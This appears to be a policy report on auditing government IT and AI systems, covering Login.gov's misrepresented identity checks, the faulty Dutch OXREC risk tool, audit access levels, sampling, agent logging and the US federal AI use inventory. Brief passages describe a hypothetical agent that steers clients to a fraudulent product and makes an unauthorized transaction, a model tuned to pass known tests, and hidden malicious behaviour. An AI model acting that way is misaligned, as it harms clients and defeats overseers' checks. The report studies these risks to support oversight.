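The main federal standard for identity checks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its second level, IAL2, requires the provider to compare the person with their identity documents, for example by matching a selfie to the photo on a driver's license. GSA told agencies that Login.gov met this level, but the service had never made that comparison for them.

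The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* quotes the findings of GSA's inspector general, Carol Ochoa. Starting in 2019, GSA knowingly billed 22 agencies more than $10 million for services that included the supposed IAL2 checks. It told its customers in February 2022 that the checks did not meet the standard, but kept billing them for IAL2. GSA also made inaccurate statements about the standard to the board that gave Login.gov extra funding.

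The inspector general's office began its evaluation in April 2022, after GSA's own lawyers alerted it to possible misconduct in the Login.gov team. It published its findings in March 2023 as *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*. Ochoa (2023) told a House subcommittee about the report on March 29 in testimony titled *The Technical and Operational Capabilities of Login.gov*. MeriTalk reported that Sonny Hashmi, a GSA commissioner, said at the same hearing that the misrepresentations were "absolutely unacceptable" and promised to carry out all the recommendations.

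None of the 22 customer agencies had found the problem, because they relied on GSA's assurances. They had some reason to, since GSA is a government agency and a shared service is meant to save its customers from repeating its work. An official who knew the standard could probably have found the gap easily by opening a test account and noticing that Login.gov never asked for a photo, a fingerprint or a visit in person. But each agency may have assumed that GSA, or one of the other 21, had already checked.

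An agency that finds a problem with Login.gov can switch to another provider. The Internal Revenue Service has used a private company, ID.me, to verify taxpayers, and Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity* reported in 2025 that many agencies still found commercial vendors cheaper. These alternatives give GSA a reason to keep agencies happy, but agencies can leave only over problems they know about.

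### Reporting and the provider's word

| Case | What overseers or customers received | Who supplied it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | A public notice of each system of records | The agency holding the records | People could sue to see their own records |
| Computer matching | Agreements and yearly board reports | The agencies doing the matching | GAO could demand the recipient's records |
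| Data centers | Inventories, closures and savings | The agencies closing the centers | GAO compared documents but did not visit |
| Login.gov | Assurances that it met the standard | GSA | None found the gap before GSA's inspector general investigated |

Uniform reporting improved oversight in these cases. Congress knew more about agencies' files after the Privacy Act than Ervin's subcommittee had been able to learn by asking, and FITARA let a House committee grade 24 agencies that it had no other practical way to compare. Login.gov's customers had no similar reports and didn't learn the truth about the service for about three years.

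Under the rule, mergers also get credit for oversight that came from the law. Congress could have used FITARA to grade agencies on their data centers even if they had never closed one, and the Privacy Act requires notices even for records that were never merged. Closing centers left auditors with fewer places to inspect, but GAO's reviews relied on paperwork anyway. In these cases, at least, overseers gained much more from reporting requirements than from the mergers.

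Reporting to Congress can be much like taking a provider's word. GAO and the House committee relied on agencies' own accounts of their savings, much as 22 agencies relied on GSA's account of Login.gov. The uniform format made the savings accounts easier to compare, so an odd figure was more likely to stand out. But if every agency had exaggerated its savings by a third, the grades might have looked normal. An inspector general with access to GSA's staff and records exposed the problems with Login.gov, but only after GSA's lawyers raised the alarm.

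Four cases are too few to prove much, and none of the systems in them used modern AI. Some of the lessons should still apply to AI because they concern people and rules. OMB removed thousands of facilities from oversight by redefining the term "data center", and SBA left its loan model off its AI inventory partly because officials had decided it wasn't AI. Reporting duties can lapse for AI as easily as they did for record matching and data centers.

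The older cases are a poorer guide to what a report on AI should contain. An auditor can visit a data center to see whether it is open, or use a test account to see whether an identity check includes a photo. How well a language model judges fraud is a matter of degree, and it can change when the vendor updates the model. An inventory could accurately record that an agency uses such a model to rate claims without showing whether the ratings are any good. An 18-month agreement also suits a match between two fixed lists better than it suits a model that the vendor may replace several times before the agreement expires.

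The 1988 verification rule may be the most useful precedent for AI. It requires an agency to check a computer's result before acting on it, which officials can do without understanding how the computer reached it. But the rule covers only matching programs. If an agency runs a model on its own records and the model gives a claim a high fraud score, the 1988 law would usually not require anyone to verify the score before stopping payment.

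## What an auditor must see to judge an AI system

Dutch probation staff advise courts on how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. Since 2018 they have used OXREC, a formula from Oxford University that converts facts about a person, such as age, income and drug use, into a percentage risk. In 2025 the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate examined the tool and found that the probation service had never calculated the risk correctly. According to the inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("Risky use of algorithms"), the software applied the formula for prisoners to people who had not been in prison, and vice versa. It also gave drug problems too little weight and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

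These faults went unnoticed for seven years, although the correct formula was public and courts received the scores. Only some kinds of evidence would have exposed them, so OXREC is a useful case for comparing five levels of access. The levels aren't strictly cumulative, since an agency might give an auditor its code but no way to run it.

### Five levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defined the terms that much later research uses. An auditor with black-box access can only send a system inputs and study its outputs. An auditor with white-box access can examine the model's internal workings, and one with grey-box access can examine part of them. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, data, code and other information about how people built and used the system. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box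 Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access to logs and settings without any of the model's internals, so an auditor offered grey-box access should ask what it includes.

#### Documents

Policies, contracts, test reports and impact assessments show what an agency intended and who approved it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that generalist auditors receive little more than this and judge only governance and process. Documents were enough to establish that the probation service had skipped a privacy assessment required by European law, and that it took no measures after a professor warned in 2020 that OXREC might discriminate. But the published formula could show only how OXREC should work, not whether the service's software followed it.

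#### Logs of inputs and outputs

Logs show what a system did to real people. An auditor can use them to count flags, compare groups and see how often staff overrule the system. The inspectorate found that the results of the service's risk tools matched its staff's final judgments about 80 percent of the time. Staff may have deferred to the tools or reached the same view from the same facts, and an auditor can't tell which from a log of results.

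An auditor could have used the published formula to recalculate the logged OXREC scores and found that they were wrong. Most AI systems have no published right answer to compare their outputs with. Logs also can't show what a system would have done if one fact about a person had been different.

#### Test cases

An auditor who can run the system can change one fact, keep the rest the same, and see how the result changes. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car. They argue that auditors should have at least this level of access, because it produces evidence about the exact system in use. With it, anyone who entered a few invented people into OXREC and worked out their scores by hand would have quickly seen that the numbers didn't match.

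The inspectorate calculated the risk for every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million in all, with and without the errors. For general reoffending, the errors put 14.4 percent of combinations in too low a risk category and 6.7 percent in too high a one. Real offenders are not spread evenly over the combinations, so DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) was not quite right to report that the system was wrong 20 percent of the time. To find out how many people got the wrong category, the inspectorate would have needed the logged answers from real cases.

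A language model accepts any text, so nobody can test every possible input. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can prove a failure exists but can't, without further assumptions, guarantee there are none. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them. Asking the model to explain an answer helps little, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached that answer.

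#### Data, code and settings

The inspectorate used the program code and its version history to identify the faults and date them to 2018, which it could not have done with test cases alone. Information about the training data explained another weakness. OXREC's weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service also used it on suspects who had not been convicted.

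A system's settings can matter as much as its code. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts in users' feeds. The change spread emotional content, and the company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the setting could have asked about it earlier. Examining the training data and method can't replace testing the finished model, because the same data can produce models that behave quite differently.

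#### Internal parameters

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. OXREC has so few that the inspectorate could read them one by one, which is how it found a drug-use weight of 0.512 that should have been 0.571. A large language model has billions, so auditors need special techniques to interpret them. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Finding no trace in the model's internal activity of whether the user was liberal or conservative would be stronger evidence that it doesn't pander than seeing no pandering in test conversations. These techniques are still imperfect, and auditors can't use them to learn how an agency used the chatbot's answers.

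#### How much is enough

Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need full access, while the title of Casper and colleagues' paper calls black-box access insufficient, but both groups accept that black-box audits have blind spots. The right level of access depends on the question. An auditor who suspects that someone has hidden a malicious behavior in a model may need its parameters. To find out why an agency stopped a benefit payment, an auditor would usually learn more from the logs, some test cases and the threshold.

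Model parameters are hard to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outside evaluators of leading models rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation. Evaluators can also have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators, one of them a British government institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were looking for dangerous capabilities, not wrongly stopped payments, but an inspector general who asked a vendor for parameters would still be asking for more than specialists usually get.

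### How many decisions to check

Suppose an agency's model has flagged many thousands of claims as possible fraud, and 1 percent of the flags are wrong. How many flags should an auditor check to be fairly sure of finding a mistake?

A randomly drawn flag has a 99 percent chance of being right, so the chance that n of them are all right is 0.99^n. The auditor wants that chance to be 5 percent or less:

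0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

If one flag in a hundred is wrong, an auditor needs to check 299 flags for a 95 percent chance that the sample will contain at least one error. If one in a thousand is wrong, the number rises to 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a close estimate of the number needed.

By the same calculation, an auditor who checks 299 random flags and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all the flags are wrong. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, because it only limits the estimated error rate among past flags, and a rare failure could still happen next month.

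The auditor also has to be able to tell when a flag is wrong, and people can disagree about what counts as wrong. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because its false alarms fell unequally on Black and white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

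#### When the agency picks the sample

The arithmetic works only if every flag has the same chance of selection. Suppose the agency sends 299 flags with complete case files because those are the easiest to find, and only one in a thousand such flags is wrong. The auditor's chance of finding an error drops from 95 percent to 26 percent, even without any intent to deceive. An agency that wanted to hide errors could send 299 flags it had already checked and found correct, which would bring the chance close to zero.

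New York City's rules on hiring software have a similar weakness. Employers must have such software audited for bias, normally with data from its past use. As Cen and Alur explain, the rules don't stop an audit from leaving out some of that data, such as records from a particular period, though the published results must disclose the omission.

#### When nobody logs the unflagged cases

An auditor who sees only the claims a model flagged can find false alarms but not missed fraud. If 2,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and the model flags 1,000 claims, 990 of them correctly, a sample of the flagged claims would make the model look excellent. Yet it would have missed 1,010 fraudulent claims, more than half the total. An auditor who also drew 299 claims at random from the 99,000 unflagged ones would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missed fraud. The auditor could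 not draw that second sample if the agency had logged only the flagged claims.

In the Small Business Administration's pandemic lending, the important group was the roughly 92,000 loans that skipped manual review. An auditor who sampled only the loans that went to reviewers would have missed all of them.

#### When the model changes midway

Suppose a vendor replaces the model midway through the year. The old version made no mistakes, but the new one gets 1 percent of its flags wrong. Only about half of a random sample of 299 flags would come from the new version, so the chance of finding an error falls to 78 percent. An auditor who found none might also approve a model that the agency no longer used.

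The remedy is to draw 299 flags from the new version alone, which requires a log of which version produced each flag. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a fuller record, "model version attestation", which is verifiable and timestamped and ties each output to the model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. Without one, an outside investigator usually can't tell whether a provider has quietly updated the model since the incident. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a version after the developer has replaced it, so that others can repeat their tests.

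### One model, many agencies

Sharing a model saves auditors some of this work. Three organizations do probation work in the Netherlands, and all three used the same OXREC software, so one inspection found the faults for all of them. If each had written its own version, the inspectorate would have had to check three programs, though some might have been correct.

Suppose 40 agencies each buy their own model, and each model has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault. On average, two agencies would have a faulty model. If all 40 share one model with the same 5 percent chance, the average is still two, but there is a 95 percent chance that no agency has the fault and a 5 percent chance that all 40 do. Better testing could lower the 5 percent chance, but any remaining fault would still affect every agency at once.

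A shared fault can also be easier to spot if someone looks at all the agencies together. If a fault affected one claim in 10,000 and each agency handled 3,000 claims a year, most agencies would see no case in a given year, and one that did might dismiss it as a fluke. Across 40 agencies there would be about 12 cases a year, enough for an auditor with all the logs to notice a pattern. On USAi, that auditor would have to collect the logs from each agency separately.

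Testing a shared model doesn't test how each agency uses it. OXREC, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, had been evaluated by its developers on Swedish prisoners before the Dutch adopted it. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it gave the one who reoffended the higher risk score 75 percent of the time in Sweden and 68 percent in the Netherlands. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Eleven of the thirteen inputs also had different definitions in the two countries. For example, the Swedish data counted a person as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch service also counted volunteering and caring for children.

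Likewise, if two American agencies sent claims to one language model, an auditor would need to test each agency's system separately, because their claimants, instructions and thresholds would differ. Vadlamani and colleagues note that teachers use a model to plan lessons while programmers use the same one to write software, and that some tasks are more likely than others to produce bad output. A model with a low overall error rate could therefore still be poor at the one task an agency needs.

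### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's counterpart to the Government Accountability Office, has tried to audit government algorithms with a common method. It began with a survey and reported that most algorithms in use were relatively simple, doing jobs such as sending letters automatically or making a first selection of benefit applications (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021). The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors consulted many agencies and wrote one.

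The Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that government agencies were using against a set of basic requirements. One of the algorithms awards housing benefits and another predicts where crime will occur. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that only three met all the requirements. Those three check whether people are medically fit to drive, match traffic fines to license plates and look for irregular benefit payments, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

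Most of the failures were ordinary. The police did not check their crime-prediction system for bias. Two organizations had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not independently verify that its software judged passport photos correctly, so it relied on the supplier's word, much as Login.gov's customers relied on GSA's. Six of the nine organizations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

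The auditors chose the nine algorithms partly for their risk and their impact on the public, so the two-thirds share that fell short may not hold for Dutch government algorithms as a whole. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that a broader count by the audit office two years later found 433 AI systems in use or tested, and that agencies had not properly assessed about half of them for risks.

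The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. The Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. The probation service raised a similar objection with the justice inspectorate, but DutchNews.nl reported that the service stopped using its risk tools while it looked into the problems.

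### When AI agents act across agencies

An AI agent is software that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching a database, sending a request or changing a record. Agents make the Dutch finding about staff access more serious, because an organization that doesn't know which employees can use a system will probably struggle to say what an agent was allowed to do in it.

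Take again the woman whose benefit claim set off a fraud alert after she changed her name. Suppose an agent now handles the claim. It queries Social Security, finds the mismatch, requests records from another agency and suspends her payment. If the agent logs in through an account that the whole benefits office shares, Social Security's log would show only that the office made a query. An auditor would need these entries to reconstruct what happened:

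| Question | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | The official who started the task and anyone who approved the suspension |
| Which system acted? | The exact model version, its instructions and its settings at that moment |
| What information did it have? | The full text that the model received, including any records it retrieved |
| What did it do? | Each request to another system, with the reply and the time |
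| Was it allowed to? | The account it used, the permissions on that account, who granted them and the result of any automatic check |
| Do the agencies' logs match? | One task number that appears in all of them |

An auditor needs to see an agent's permissions as well as its log of actions, because permissions help to show who should fix a problem. If an agent suspends payments, the log would look the same whether or not an official had given it the authority to do so. If an official had, the auditor should ask whether that was wise. If nobody had, the agent got past a control, and the agency has a security fault.

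Some of these entries disappear quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the text that the model received among the evidence that decays fastest. It usually vanishes when the request ends unless someone saves it. The training data lasts longest, but it usually stays with the developer.

They illustrate the consequences with an invented case in which a financial firm's agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The firm has the logs and can show that its automatic checks ran as configured, but it can't see inside the model. The developer traces the behavior to corrupted training examples. The regulator sees only the outputs, and by the time it investigates, the developer has updated the model. They rate confidence in the developer's conclusion as high, in the firm's as medium and in the regulator's as low. An inspector general without access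 to logs could easily end up in the regulator's position, and whether the agency or its vendor owns the logs may depend on their contract.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The inspectorate considers OXREC a high-risk AI system and says that most of the requirements will apply to it from August 2030. The probation service had not prepared for them because it had decided that OXREC wasn't AI, as the Small Business Administration had decided about its loan model.

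Good logs are of little use if nobody reads them after an agent goes into service. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). The officials described a process in which an event such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature triggers a review by data protection or security specialists, who can veto the change. These specialists generally don't monitor a system after approving it. Some officials said they had cut back projects before showing them to the reviewers. Only one official worked in an organization with a dedicated AI oversight body that had formal authority.

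Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents will make this arrangement harder to sustain. An agent can produce far more events than reviewers could approve one by one, and it may work across departments that already struggle to agree on who is responsible for a joint project. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. All six officials had taken an AI course that the lead researcher coordinated. They mainly described the oversight of existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are largely a forecast.

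The researchers recommend that the departments using agents take on more of the daily oversight, because their staff know the work best and could spot a strange decision soonest. But those staff would also be checking a tool that influences their own judgment, so the researchers would keep some oversight at the center.

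## The public inventory of federal AI uses

An inspector general can't ask for a system's logs without knowing that the system exists. The main way to learn that a civilian agency has an AI system is the AI use case inventory, a list that each agency updates at least once a year. Agencies publish most of it, and OMB combines the public versions into one file.

### How a use gets onto the list

President Trump created the inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960. The order required agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI that were unclassified and nonsensitive, according to GAO's 2025 review of generative AI. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The act requires OMB's director to have agencies keep an inventory, share it with each other and publish it as far as practicable.

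That legal duty expires around February 21, 2028 unless Congress extends it. The text printed in the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* gave OMB 60 days from December 23, 2022 to impose the requirement, which then continues "for a period of 5 years". Vought's memorandum also requires the inventory and sets no end date, but a later OMB director could replace the memorandum, as Vought did with the Biden administration's version.

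Most entries start with the people running a project. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the manager responsible for an AI tool is supposed to submit an entry as soon as the unit approves resources for it. The IRS sends its list to the Treasury Department, which publishes it as part of its own. Each agency's chief AI officer is responsible for its entire inventory, and OMB checks the inventory against the required fields. This check can reveal missing answers, but OMB would have to consult other sources to find false ones.

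OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their lists and until January 28, 2026 to publish them. OMB had posted its instructions online in earlier years but did not post these, and FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* relied on a copy the outlet had obtained.

The form has up to 23 fields for each use. They include:

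- the problem that the AI is meant to solve, and its outputs
- whether the use is in development, in a pilot, deployed or retired
- the vendor, and the name of any system with an authorization to operate
- the data that trained or tested the model
- whether the use involves personal information
- whether it is high-impact.

For each deployed high-impact use, the inventory has nine more fields on safeguards such as testing, independent review and appeals. Eight are multiple choice or checkboxes, so a reader can learn that an agency completed an impact assessment but not the results. OMB doesn't ask for the model's version, the threshold for flagging someone, the number of people affected or how long the agency keeps its logs. An auditor can use the inventory to decide which system to ask about, but has to get almost all the evidence elsewhere.

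### The 2025 count

OMB published the combined inventory in April 2026. It listed 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found entries from only 41 agencies. The other 15 probably reported that they used no AI.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that 1,818 uses, about half of the total, were deployed or in pilots. Agencies had retired about 9 percent, and most of the rest were still in development. Agencies rated 445 uses as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of those but had deployed only 90 by April.

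News outlets reported growth of both 105 percent and about 70 percent, because they started from different totals for 2024:

- From 1,757 uses to 3,611 is an increase of 105 percent.
- From 2,133 uses to 3,611 is an increase of 69 percent.

FedScoop wrote that the 2024 inventory "ultimately" held 2,133 uses, so 1,757 was probably an early, incomplete count. If so, 69 percent is the better figure.

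Part of the 70 percent increase in disclosed uses in 2025 reflects a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that most of the additions were research the agency had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total rose 51 percent, from 2,115 to 3,186, and some of that increase may also come from better reporting.

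### What the inventory leaves out

Congress exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory. OMB also excludes AI inside any agency's national security systems, which have their own rules. The Pentagon's exemption also covers unclassified office work, so GenAI.mil doesn't have to be listed.

Agencies can also leave out most research, but they must include it if they aim to build a tool for their own use, have agreed to put the AI into operation, or already let it significantly influence decisions about individuals. Agencies have had trouble applying these rules. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department told GAO that a clarification of what counts as research had lowered their inventory totals in 2024. Both totals jumped in 2025.

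OMB lets agencies report 20 common AI uses once for the whole agency, however many offices have them. These include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code and sorting email. If one of these uses is high-impact, the agency must still give it a separate entry.

Agencies may withhold a use from the public if the law would let them refuse to release the information, but they still have to report it to OMB. They may not withhold a use to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or an embarrassing mistake. The public can't easily check whether an agency has followed that rule. The Justice Department said it had withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the department's descriptions were so ambiguous that he could hardly tell how good the tools were or who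 was auditing them.

Brookings points out that the inventory also doesn't account for AI that DOGE deployed. This is a serious gap, given how much access DOGE's teams had to agency systems.

#### Tools the tax agency missed

An agency can also leave out a tool by mistake. In March 2026 GAO published an audit of the IRS, whose internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. Of these, 65 were too sensitive for the public list or were exempt research. GAO could examine all 126, interview the staff responsible and look for tools that nobody had listed.

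The auditors found at least one flaw in 62 entries. More than a quarter of all entries left out how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency, and nearly a tenth left out its status, such as whether it was already in operation. The IRS had also listed some tools late. In November 2022 it began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025.

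Other tools were missing altogether. The IRS had not listed the AI that ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, because the officials responsible didn't know the company used any. The agency's criminal investigators had left out several tools that gather online information for building cases. They said they found OMB's 2024 instructions unclear about commercial products, and might also have left tools out to avoid revealing information outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven more uses to the inventory.

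The IRS could have been missing still more AI uses, because its procurement staff had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI. The agency already had software with an AI feature for searching contracts, and had listed that software in its inventory, but as of May 2025 it had no plans to use the software to look for other AI.

Staff cuts made the problem worse. In early 2025, the IRS suspended its quality reviews of entries, and its AI governance team began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials argued that a partial entry was better than none. That is reasonable for colleagues who can call the contact, but a partial entry is much less useful to the public. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it issued a policy with clearer rules on contracted and sensitive AI.

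### Who decides what is high-impact

If an agency decides a use isn't high-impact, it doesn't have to apply OMB's safeguards. Vought's memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, but an official can overcome the presumption by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation, which OMB sees only if it asks.

In 2025, agencies listed 110 AI uses that were presumed high-impact but that they had decided were not. Many argued that the AI was not "a principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". The Biden administration's rules had covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome.

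Of the uses that Brookings could match across both years, 175 kept an equivalent label under the new wording, 32 lost it, and eight gained it for the first time. The 32 that lost it included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, took a similar position on hiring in August 2026. It advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact, even though pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM argued that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review itself justifies the decision.

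This makes sense if the official really does the review. But an official with 500 applications might read only the AI's summaries, and the inventory has no field for how carefully officials check the AI's work. OPM accepted that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that an AI recommendation could still greatly affect who gets a job without the tool having to meet any of the safeguards.

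Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, prefers to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Officials could answer that question more easily, but it would probably cover many minor tools as well as the important ones.

SBA had a dispute of this kind with its inspector general. GAO found that SBA did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. The inventory listed no high-impact uses. In September the inspector general reported that SBA had left out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, apparently its work with the data company Palantir. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed.

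SBA might not have had to apply the safeguards in either case. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still list them in the inventory.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after Vought's memorandum, to apply the safeguards to their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked their updated inventories.

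| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It filled in the nine safeguard fields for all 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to development. |
| Labor | It reported full compliance and listed one high-impact use. |
| NASA | It said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but nobody had completed the independent review. |
| State | It retired one high-impact use. Its other two had no information on appeals. |
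| Environmental Protection Agency | It relabeled one use as not high-impact. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. |
| Energy | It relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. |
| GSA | It said it had not needed to stop any use, but its inventory did not give risk levels. |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | They posted no update and did not reply. |

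Relabeling can be an honest correction. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and if staff mainly used them for routine office work, the old label was probably wrong. But relabeling also frees an agency from testing a tool just as the tests are due. An outsider would need to know what staff used Copilot for to judge whether the relabeling was an honest correction.

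Homeland Security's missed inventory deadline mattered more because its agents use an app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West, a Brookings fellow, rejected that as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

If an agency can't meet a required safeguard, its chief AI officer can waive it after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had rated the tool as not high-impact.

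Agencies may find it easier to reclassify a use than to justify a waiver. Vought's memorandum also requires a public summary of each determination, but OMB's 2025 instructions set a deadline only for publishing waivers.

Brookings reported that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. That figure probably describes the inventories before agencies updated them in April. VA's 90 completed entries alone are 20 percent of all 445 high-impact uses, deployed or not, so 85 percent could not have been incomplete after VA's update.

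### When one entry covers thousands of tasks

OMB defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which AI helps an agency do its work. The definition suits a tool with one use, such as a model that scores loan applications, but it suits a general assistant less well because employees keep finding new uses for it.

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported deploying at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If 10,000 employees each gave a chatbot two tasks a day, it would handle 20,000 tasks a day, but the agency might report it as a single line in the inventory.

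The number of inventory entries could fall while agencies use more AI. Suppose 40 agencies each list three separate writing tools. If they all replace those tools with USAi and each lists it once, the total drops from 120 entries to 40, even if twice as many employees now use AI.

The IRS and GAO disagreed about how to list a shared model in the inventory. The IRS had developed the model to help select tax returns to audit for research. Two other units later used it to find returns with a high risk of noncompliance, and the IRS put all three uses in one entry because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because the units dealt with different groups of taxpayers, so the risks might differ and one use might need safeguards that another did not. GAO has the better argument, since a model that works well for one group can work badly for another.

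Separate entries can hide what systems have in common. Government Executive found 102 entries that used a version of Copilot and 25 that mentioned Anthropic's Claude. A list like that is useful when a model has a fault, or when the White House orders agencies to stop using it, as it did with Claude in 2026. But Brookings found that most entries in the 2025 inventory had no details about who developed the system, so the actual counts could be higher. Even an entry that names the vendor may not show which version of the model the agency uses or whether it gets the model through a shared platform.

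Shared data is harder still to trace. OMB asks agencies what data was used to train or test a model and whether the use involves personal information that the agency maintains, but not which other agencies' records the system uses when making a decision. In the earlier example of the woman who changed her name, the benefits agency could fill in every field without mentioning that the mismatch came from Social Security's records.

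Outsiders also have trouble following a tool from one year to the next. Each use is supposed to have a permanent identification number, but OMB lets agencies remove the numbers from their public inventories. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which fails if an agency renames a tool or merges it into a larger system.

### How much agencies should have to report

OMB argues that commercial software now contains so much AI that it would be "impracticable" to list every instance separately. This is convincing for ordinary office tools. The IRS did not have enough staff to check 126 entries, and listing every grammar checker would make the serious uses harder to find.

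Supporters of lighter rules also worry that paperwork keeps agencies from using helpful tools. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Brookings shares some of this concern and lists a risk-averse culture among the obstacles to AI in government.

But Brookings also argues that better inventories would make the public more willing to trust the government's AI. Friedler told FedScoop that VA's 2025 inventory had less detail than the previous one on how the department protected veterans from inappropriate uses. She said VA might still have been taking the same precautions, but she had much less confidence in them when she couldn't see them. Anex-Ries pointed out that a high-impact label doesn't stop an agency from using a tool, and OPM's memo also said so.

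The reporting burden is a weaker argument against detailed reports on high-impact AI, because such AI made up only 12 percent of the 2025 inventory. But a general assistant can become high-impact without anyone buying or building anything new. OMB lets agencies report the summarizing of long reports just once, while VA lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact, and the same chatbot could do both. If a claims examiner began to rely on its summaries of medical files to decide who gets benefits, the agency would probably have to submit a new entry to OMB, which it could do only if someone noticed the change.

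## Inspectors general and systems shared between agencies

An inspector general who finds an AI system on an agency's inventory still needs a right to see the system's records. That right is very broad within the inspector general's own agency but much weaker elsewhere. On a shared platform such as USAi, another agency holds much of the evidence.

### The right to "all records"

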